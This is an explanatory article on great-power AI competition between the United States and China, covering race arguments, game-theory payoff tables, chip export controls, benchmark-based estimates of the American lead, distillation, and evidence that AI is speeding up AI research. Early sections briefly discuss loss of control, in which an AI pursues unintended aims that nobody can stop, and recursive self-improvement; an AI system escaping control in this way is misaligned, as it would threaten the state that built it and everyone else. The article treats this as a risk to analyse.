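# Great-power competition over advanced AI: racing, restraint and economic upheaval

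## What the competition is about and the terms used to describe it

Great-power competition over advanced AI is the rivalry between states, chiefly the United States and China, to build the most capable AI and use it for economic and military ends. Observers often compare it with the nuclear arms race or the space race. Unlike the atomic bomb, advanced AI comes from private companies, which sell it to the public as they develop it, and the two governments mostly influence its development from outside. The rivalry affects safety because developers in a hurry have less time to test what they build. It also matters for economic policy because the competitors may build AI that can do most of the work people now do for a living.

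### Who controls what

Every competitor needs compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Export controls are Washington's main source of leverage over China. In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. At home, the American government buys AI for its armed forces and sets the rules for developers. China's government steers its industry through national plans and could in principle gather the country's compute into one state project. It has made no concerted move to do so, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the race idea.

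On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed a one-page accord on self-regulation at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia designs chips, and the other five train AI models. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. All these firms stand to gain or lose from what governments believe about the race, so they have an interest in how it is described.

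Other states hold narrow but vital parts of the supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits.

### The main terms

The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all paid mental work at least as well as people do. Companies and officials more often call this "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

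Official documents do not always distinguish human-level AI from superintelligence. The definition of AGI in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* begins with systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and ends with systems that beat the sharpest minds at every task. Human-level AI would be enough to upset labour markets, but the case for military dominance usually rests on superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of racing, notes that with human-level AI a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy rather than by having it first. The route from human-level AI to superintelligence would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so that progress speeds up.

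Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that a system strong enough to overwhelm the armies of great powers would, once out of control, threaten the state that built it as much as any other.

American official usage now departs from these definitions. President Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the new term takes the old one's legal definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. That would include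 a film-recommendation engine. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella found that the State Department described Pax Silica, its initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, as an effort on "Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times later on the same page. In an American government text from late 2026, "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean AI of any kind. The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and keeps the narrow sense.

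### Four claims that travel together

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival or overtake it. Restraint means deliberately going slower than one could, from a modest slowdown to a full halt. People who argue that the United States must win "the AI race" usually make four claims at once, each of which needs its own evidence.

The claim that *a race is under way* is about countries' aims, so rapid progress in two countries does not establish it. Both could be hurrying for the sake of profit or growth, with neither responding to the other. China's published plans focus mostly on using AI across its industries.

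Some people describe the competition as a race with a finish line, usually human-level AI or superintelligence. Not everyone who wants America to win agrees. Transformer quotes David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, for whom winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That describes market share, which a country can gain one year and lose a few years later. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", though he spoke before the advances of 2026.

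*The winner gains lasting power.* The usual term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. Being first to develop a technology does not guarantee such a lead. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that much stronger powers often fail to subdue even weak opponents, citing the American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

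*Racing is therefore wise.* This is the largest of the four steps because it needs premises that the other three do not supply. A state can finish ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if neither had raced. Mateusz divides the pro-race argument somewhat differently, which makes two of the extra premises explicit. One is that American dominance would be good. The other is that a national effort to achieve it remains the best bet even after China, or an ally, has reacted.

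### Three models of the rivalry

Much of the disagreement over that last step is about which model fits. The oldest model, the security dilemma, describes a spiral in which one state's measures for its own safety make another state feel less safe, and the other responds in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed it in a 1978 article on which Katzke and Futerman draw. Mateusz applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that an American crash programme, which its supporters justify by pointing to a Chinese one, might itself cause China to start one. Words may have a similar effect. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance". Transformer recounts that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said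 this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Game theory makes the choice more exact. Suppose each government can either hold back or race, and a higher number means a better result for it. In each cell the American number comes first. An outcome is stable (a "Nash equilibrium") if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma the numbers might look like this:

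| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 (stable) |

If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 10 if both had held back. A promise of restraint is worth little here, since each side gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

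Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead. Their numbers differ from those above in a single respect, which is that a state racing alone gets 2 and not 12:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 (stable) | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 (stable) |

Now the best reply to restraint is restraint, and the best reply to racing is racing. There are two stable outcomes, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects of the other. (Katzke and Futerman print the two mixed cells with the numbers reversed. In the usual order, row player first, that would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts their own text. The table above follows the text.)

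Suppose the United States believes that China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* exceeds one ninth, about 11 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to joint restraint. If joint restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to one half.

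The two tables also show that the dispute is mainly about the payoff for racing alone, which game theory cannot determine. Someone who thinks a lone winner would be safe and dominant will rate that payoff high and see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who expects the lone racer to provoke a war or lose control of what it has built will rate it low and see a trust dilemma.

A trust dilemma can end in a race even between states that understand the danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. They treat a Chinese success as equally disastrous for the United States whether or not China controls the system. A government that cares above all about its own survival would then go ahead, because 10 per cent is the smaller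 risk. If inspections or some other assurance brought the chance of China building it below 10 per cent, the government would hold back.

### How the idea reached Washington

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". He was not writing about China in particular. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of the relevant chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce such an advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

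In 2017 China's State Council announced the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which alarmed American defence circles. Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In the commission's *Final Report*, the executive director describes the mission from Congress as maintaining the American advantage, so its members largely took the need to compete as given. In 2021 they called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer traces the export controls of October 2022 to a small circle of policy staff, among them Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission and had earlier studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. After the release of ChatGPT that November, more officials came to believe that human-level AI was near, would arrive suddenly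 and would give its first owner lasting dominance.

Two essays took the argument to a wider public in 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He founded an investment firm focused on AGI that, according to Transformer, now manages more than $1.5 billion. In the other essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined.

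In November 2024 all twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, voted for a report that recommended racing to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its leading proposal was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for this purpose. The executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give the project's supplies the top priority rating.

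Transformer argues that the idea spread so widely because companies promoted it for their own benefit. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restrictions on American firms would let Chinese ones pull ahead. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more to counter China and won large Pentagon contracts. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests claimed it would give China the lead. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the think tanks and congressional fellowships that shaped Biden-era policy.

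The officials give a different account. Their commission heard 59 expert witnesses in six public hearings across all its subjects and received classified briefings. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the programme to his fellow commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China's progress could surprise it at any time and not wait for intelligence agencies to report that America had fallen behind. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged that there were risks but said he would still rather the American government had it than the Chinese. A few weeks before the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that startled Washington, and Kuiken's colleague Randall Schriver thought the timing helped the case for tighter export controls.

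Commercial motives are clear in several of Transformer's cases, but they do not explain all of the policy. The 2022 controls reduced American chip makers' sales, and Nvidia has opposed such controls while Anthropic has pressed for more, each in the name of beating China. The officials' account has a different weakness. Kuiken argues for a precaution against surprise, which is reasonable for a security official, but the argument does not establish what China intends. Mateusz relays the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The commission may have had such evidence in its classified material, but it published none. DeepSeek's model, released two months after the report, showed that a Chinese company could build such a model but did not establish what the Chinese state had decided to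 pursue.

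## How large the American lead is and what each government wants

American companies still lead in late 2026, with the best Chinese models roughly three to nine months behind. The range is wide because analysts use different tests and count the months differently. The gap also changed considerably during the year. In July, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

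### Months and test scores

The longest record of the American lead comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of that index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. These figures cover models released up to about December 2025.

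The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. It assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve rising from 0 to 1, so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On CAISI's published scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that V4 solves half the time.

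Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models for buyers, publishes scores and not months. Its index shows the American lead growing sixfold in half a year:

| Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 57 (Kimi K3) | 3 |
| September 2026 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra) | 44 (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3) | 9 |
| December 2026 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 18 |

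Much of that growth comes from changes to the test. In the September scores, which the newsletter The Code archived, the two models that led in July both scored lower under the revised index. Kimi K3 fell from 57 to 44 and Fable 5 from 60 to 50, so the gap between them widened from three points to six. Newer American models account for the other three points of growth.

The December scores come from 钛媒体's *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), a column by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng. Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index again at the end of October, adding real software engineering, research tasks and more private questions. Qi writes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old version and twelfth under the new one. Although his stake in Chinese AI gave him reason to object, he thinks the revision was reasonable because long, difficult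 work now separates good models from weaker ones.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the same model. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an earlier American model on the Progress Index, a separate Artificial Analysis measure. It also gives a smaller gap on the main index, 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The two accounts may use different versions of the index or different model settings.

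### Why the estimates differ

The gap looks smaller on easy tests. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, where every model scored near or above 90 per cent, DeepSeek's V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of two points. On PortBench, a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, it trailed by 34 points. DeepSeek's own report used other benchmarks and found V4 about as good as American models released two months earlier. A developer can choose tests that flatter its model, and public tests can leak into training data. CAISI is part of the US government, which is one of the competitors, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set cannot fairly measure models from several years.

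This explains some of the small percentages in the press. In April, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the gap at 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June was 6 per cent, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported about 3 per cent, a few weeks after Artificial Analysis had shown a gap of 9 points in 53, or 17 per cent. A percentage gap in test scores does not correspond to a fixed amount of time or a fixed difference in usefulness.

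Turning scores into months requires another choice, because companies release models every few weeks or months and a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to date the lag: from the nearest American model above the Chinese one, from the nearest below it, or from smooth trend lines through both countries' models, which scaling01 prefers. The first method gives a lag of only five weeks for Kimi K3, which came out in July and scored 57. Fable 5, the first American model to beat that score, had come out on 9 June.

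The size of the lead also depends on the ability being measured. A model can be five weeks behind on a general index and much further behind in a field of military interest, such as hacking. That same month CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so an average of 20 times. These are preliminary results from a few tests, but hacking is one of the abilities that governments worry about most.

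The amount of progress in a month of lead also changes over time. Qi cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that pace, a seven-month lag covers as much progress as thirteen months used to.

### From chip factories to models

The United States has a larger lead in compute than in models. Factories such as TSMC's use ASML's machines to produce processors, which need fast, high-bandwidth memory. Cloud companies install the processors in data centres, and AI companies use that compute to run experiments, train models and serve customers.

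Washington's controls act mainly on the early links of the chain. They keep the most advanced printing machines (EUV, for extreme ultraviolet) out of China and restrict sales of other chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory and the best finished processors. Equipment restrictions work slowly, by reducing the number of chips Chinese factories can make in later years, while restrictions on finished chips reduce what Chinese companies can buy now. American law is weaker further along the chain because it covers the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet.

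The most quoted estimates of the result come from *2028*, a policy paper that Anthropic published in May 2026. Anthropic has an interest in the tighter controls the paper argues for, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. Citing an analysis of product roadmaps, the paper says that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites "one study" for the estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic does not identify who carried out the analysis or the study.

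The two estimates measure different things. The first compares two companies' yearly production, based on roadmaps that either company may not meet. It leaves out Huawei's domestic rivals and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The elevenfold advantage depends on the United States strengthening its restrictions. It is also much smaller than the 25 to 1 implied by a 4 per cent share, probably in part because Chinese companies do much of their work on American chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay from November 2025, put the existing advantage at ten to one in raw computing power and predicted that it would grow.

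Private spending on AI is also higher in the United States. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but these figures exclude the tens of billions that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors.

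The United States has a tenfold advantage in compute but leads by only a few months, which is perhaps less than we should expect if compute matters so much. Chinese engineers have made their models cheaper to train and run, and have found ways round the controls. Companies that follow can also learn from published research what already works.

### Smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation

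Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who opposes the export controls, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing*.

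Chinese companies can rent American chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in South-East Asian data centres, on American chips they could not legally import into China.

In distillation, a company sends a rival's finished model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Qi explains that for difficult work, the most valuable material is the whole sequence of steps the stronger model takes as it reads a large program, finds the fault, tests a repair and tries again after failing. American companies forbid this use of their models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that teams it linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September it reported a larger campaign. Qi points out that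 these are Anthropic's own attributions and that the Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details.

Sources disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Anthropic describes distillation and illicit compute as the reason Chinese laboratories have stayed close. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a stronger model's outputs give a new model a good start in reasoning but are far from the main driver, and that losing them would not slow Chinese companies much. Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience helping American companies build businesses in China, notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that most laboratories, including American ones, distil one another's models. He adds that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China. Nobody has published an experiment that would settle the question,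 such as a comparison of two full-scale models that differ only in whether they were trained on a rival's outputs.

How much of China's progress depends on the United States matters for any proposal that America should slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models for research. They want to know how the gap would change if American companies deliberately slowed down. If China could keep up its present speed unaided and American companies halved theirs, China would close a six-month lead in a year. If much of China's speed depends on the United States, slowing American companies would slow China too, and the lead would last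 longer.

### Whether the controls slow China

Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and cites Chinese executives as evidence. Leaders of top Chinese laboratories name scarce compute as a chief constraint and blame the controls for it. An executive at a Chinese cloud company described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". Anthropic expects that closing the remaining loopholes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

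Graylin believes the policy is self-defeating. He estimates that the gap in models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while Washington was tightening the controls. Chinese firms have more reason to buy from domestic chipmakers when they are cut off from American products, and some already optimise their models for local chips. Washington loses bargaining power as China relies less on American technology.

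The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it appears. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have advanced with unlimited American chips. CAISI also estimated the gap at eight months in the spring of 2026, well above Graylin's figure. Graylin accepts that restrictions on chipmaking equipment have limited Chinese producers in the near term, and that their products remain one or two generations behind the best. Anthropic responds to the argument about self-sufficiency by pointing out that Beijing began its big investments in semiconductors years before the controls. The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they could still have added to it.

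Both sides may be right about the chip industry, because controls can speed up China's chipmakers and still leave Chinese AI companies with a smaller share of the world's compute for several years. For example, if Huawei increased its output by half in a year and Nvidia tripled its own, Huawei's share would fall from 4 to 2 per cent. A government that expects the decisive period to come before 2030 will care most about China's share of compute, while one that expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to worry about creating an independent Chinese supplier.

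Beijing has also limited its own companies' access to American chips. After Washington permitted sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia processor, Chinese firms needed their government's approval to buy it. In the spring of 2026, Graylin interpreted remarks by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick to mean that Nvidia had sold them none. The approval rule makes sense if Beijing values independence from American suppliers more than a quick gain in compute.

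On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but lets foreigners use them through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It exempts technology that companies have already made public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. American rules similarly leave the remote use of chips largely unrestricted.

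The evidence that the controls feed mistrust comes mostly from how people on each side describe the other. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on the security risks of Chinese AI that put China 3 to 12 months behind and asked the Commerce Department to assess every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. 虎嗅网 published a Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), with an introduction by the journal *Beijing Cultural Review* (文化纵横). The journal's editors wrote that the alleged threats served to lobby for suppressing China, and recalled how America had cut Russia off from software and information services after the invasion of Ukraine. One introduction does not establish what Chinese officials think, but the security dilemma predicts this kind of reaction.

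Anthropic, by contrast, expects safety talks to go best when the American lead is large, but it gives no historical example. Graylin thinks that every channel closed over chips is a lost chance to discuss safety. However, according to Axios, the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue in September 2026 while the chip controls were in force.

### What Beijing wants

China's main AI policy, "AI+", aims at wide adoption. In August 2025 the State Council called for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet those targets with models some months behind the frontier. Anthropic regards Beijing as highly motivated to lead, but it also describes AI+ as a programme for integrating AI into the economy and the state. It warns that fast adoption could itself give China an advantage, including in policing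 and war.

The *Beijing Cultural Review* editors describe China's goals in similar terms. They list using AI in every industry, shaping the technology by the common values of humanity, and helping poorer countries catch up digitally. This is how China presents itself at international conferences, so it is weak evidence of what its leaders would do with a decisive lead. The adoption targets are better evidence because officials and companies have to act on them.

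Some Chinese companies do aim higher. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that its goal is artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called general intelligence a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Like American executives, both men were speaking for companies that need to attract talent, customers or investors. Graylin describes a crowded market in which the laboratories compete to survive. Zhipu earns most of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own machines, and MiniMax earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from sales abroad. Graylin believes that neither government had much idea of DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025, which would suggest that DeepSeek was not the centre of a state programme.

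Beijing could still change course. Graylin notes that the state can direct these companies when it sees a critical national interest, and that it has recently pushed some of them to prepare their models for Chinese chips before release. Qi is now publicly arguing for such a change. He believes that AI will increasingly build its own successors and that a follower deprived of distillation could fall further behind, so China needs a self-contained research system. Qi is an entrepreneur, not an official, but American advocates of a race started from much the same worry.

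On the public evidence, China is competing hard for AI leadership and industrial use, and some of its companies want superintelligence, but it remains unproven that the state is racing for it. Secret programmes could exist, though a large one would need a great deal of compute, which Chinese laboratories say they lack.

### What Washington wants

American policy is more openly about winning. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a call for global dominance and has three parts: faster innovation, more data centres and energy, and leadership in diplomacy and security abroad. The last part includes "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and software together. Much of the plan aims at adoption and market share, and it has a good deal in common with China's AI+ policy.

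Washington's decisions on chips fit that reading better than a sprint to superintelligence. A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world permanently would have little reason to let its rival buy H200s. Allowing the sales makes more sense for an administration that also wants foreign companies to keep using American technology.

The strongest evidence that America is racing to superintelligence comes from its private sector. Graylin puts the technology companies' planned capital spending at over $800 billion a year and describes the country as sprinting towards superintelligence while China collects the gains from ordinary uses of AI. That description fits several American companies, which openly say they want to build superintelligence. The government helps them with chip controls and support for new data centres. Like them, it wants to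 stay ahead of China, but its published plans do not commit it to reaching superintelligence first.

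## How a lead in AI could become lasting dominance

A lead of a few months temporarily gives American companies and agencies better models than their Chinese counterparts have. For this lead to become a decisive strategic advantage, AI progress would have to become so fast that followers could not catch up. The leading state would also have to turn its better AI into military or economic power while the lead lasted. Because the leader's main rivals have nuclear weapons, that power would have to include some protection against retaliation. The leader's government would also have to be willing to use that power.

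Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, describes two ways a lead in AI could become lasting dominance in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* A superintelligence might cripple a rival's military command by hacking, or it might improve itself so quickly that nobody could match its owner's science. Wang doubts that either would give the United States a lasting monopoly. If lasting dominance required four steps, and each had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all four would succeed about 41 per cent of the time. The speed of AI progress matters most, because very fast progress would make every later step easier.

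### What a lead of several months amounts to

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, most of them in software. It now doubles about every 3.6 months.

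If a capability doubles every *d* months and the follower reaches each level *L* months after the leader, the leader's capability is always 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's. The table gives approximate ratios for METR's doubling time and for a doubling time half as long.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 10 |
| 12 months | 10 | 100 |
| 24 months | 100 | 10,000 |

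If both sides' models improve at the same steady rate, the ratio of the task lengths they can handle stays the same. With a six-month lead, the leader's models might finish 27-hour tasks when the follower's could finish tasks of about 8.5 hours. A year later the figures would be roughly 270 and 85 hours, so the leader's models would still handle tasks about three times as long.

A lead widens when growth speeds up. If the leader's doubling time falls to 1.8 months, and the follower's does the same six months later, when it reaches the level at which the leader sped up, the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's rises from 3 to 10 during those six months and then stops rising. If the follower never sped up, the ratio would reach about 32 after a year and keep growing. Runaway dominance therefore requires either progress that keeps accelerating or a follower that cannot repeat what the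 leader did.

Task length is also a poor measure of national power. A model that can finish tasks ten times as long does not make an army ten times as strong, and may not even do ten times as much useful office work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's task lengths with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. At METR's doubling time, a factor of 33 equals about 18 months of progress, which is more than the American lead.

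### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence of recursive self-improvement comes from Anthropic, where a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

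Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The result also partly depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the internal ones rule this out. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it had a financial interest in appearing to move fast. At the start of November, it wrote in its securities filing for the sale that it might soon meet its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing of 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected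 from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

A doubled pace of progress would imply that AI multiplies researchers' labour by much more than two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study.) Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If compute has grown no faster than before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need compute. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the output then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about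 ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. Such reports are a weak check, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them by 19 per cent. The estimate also depends heavily on the square root. If experiments mattered twice as much as labour, the same speed-up would require 8 to 27 times the labour. Cotra stresses the uncertainty but notes that a naive extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year.

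The doubling may have come not from AI assistance but from Anthropic receiving the benefit of a new training method a year or more after OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90 per cent to April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason through problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that this earlier jump was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show one jump of similar size in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, we might expect the frontier to be moving at four times its original speed, and it is not.

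METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. But it claims that AI is the main reason progress is *still* fast, and Anthropic redacted the evidence for that. The difference matters for dominance because rivals can copy the jump that a developer gets from a new training method, while self-improvement might give that developer one jump after another.

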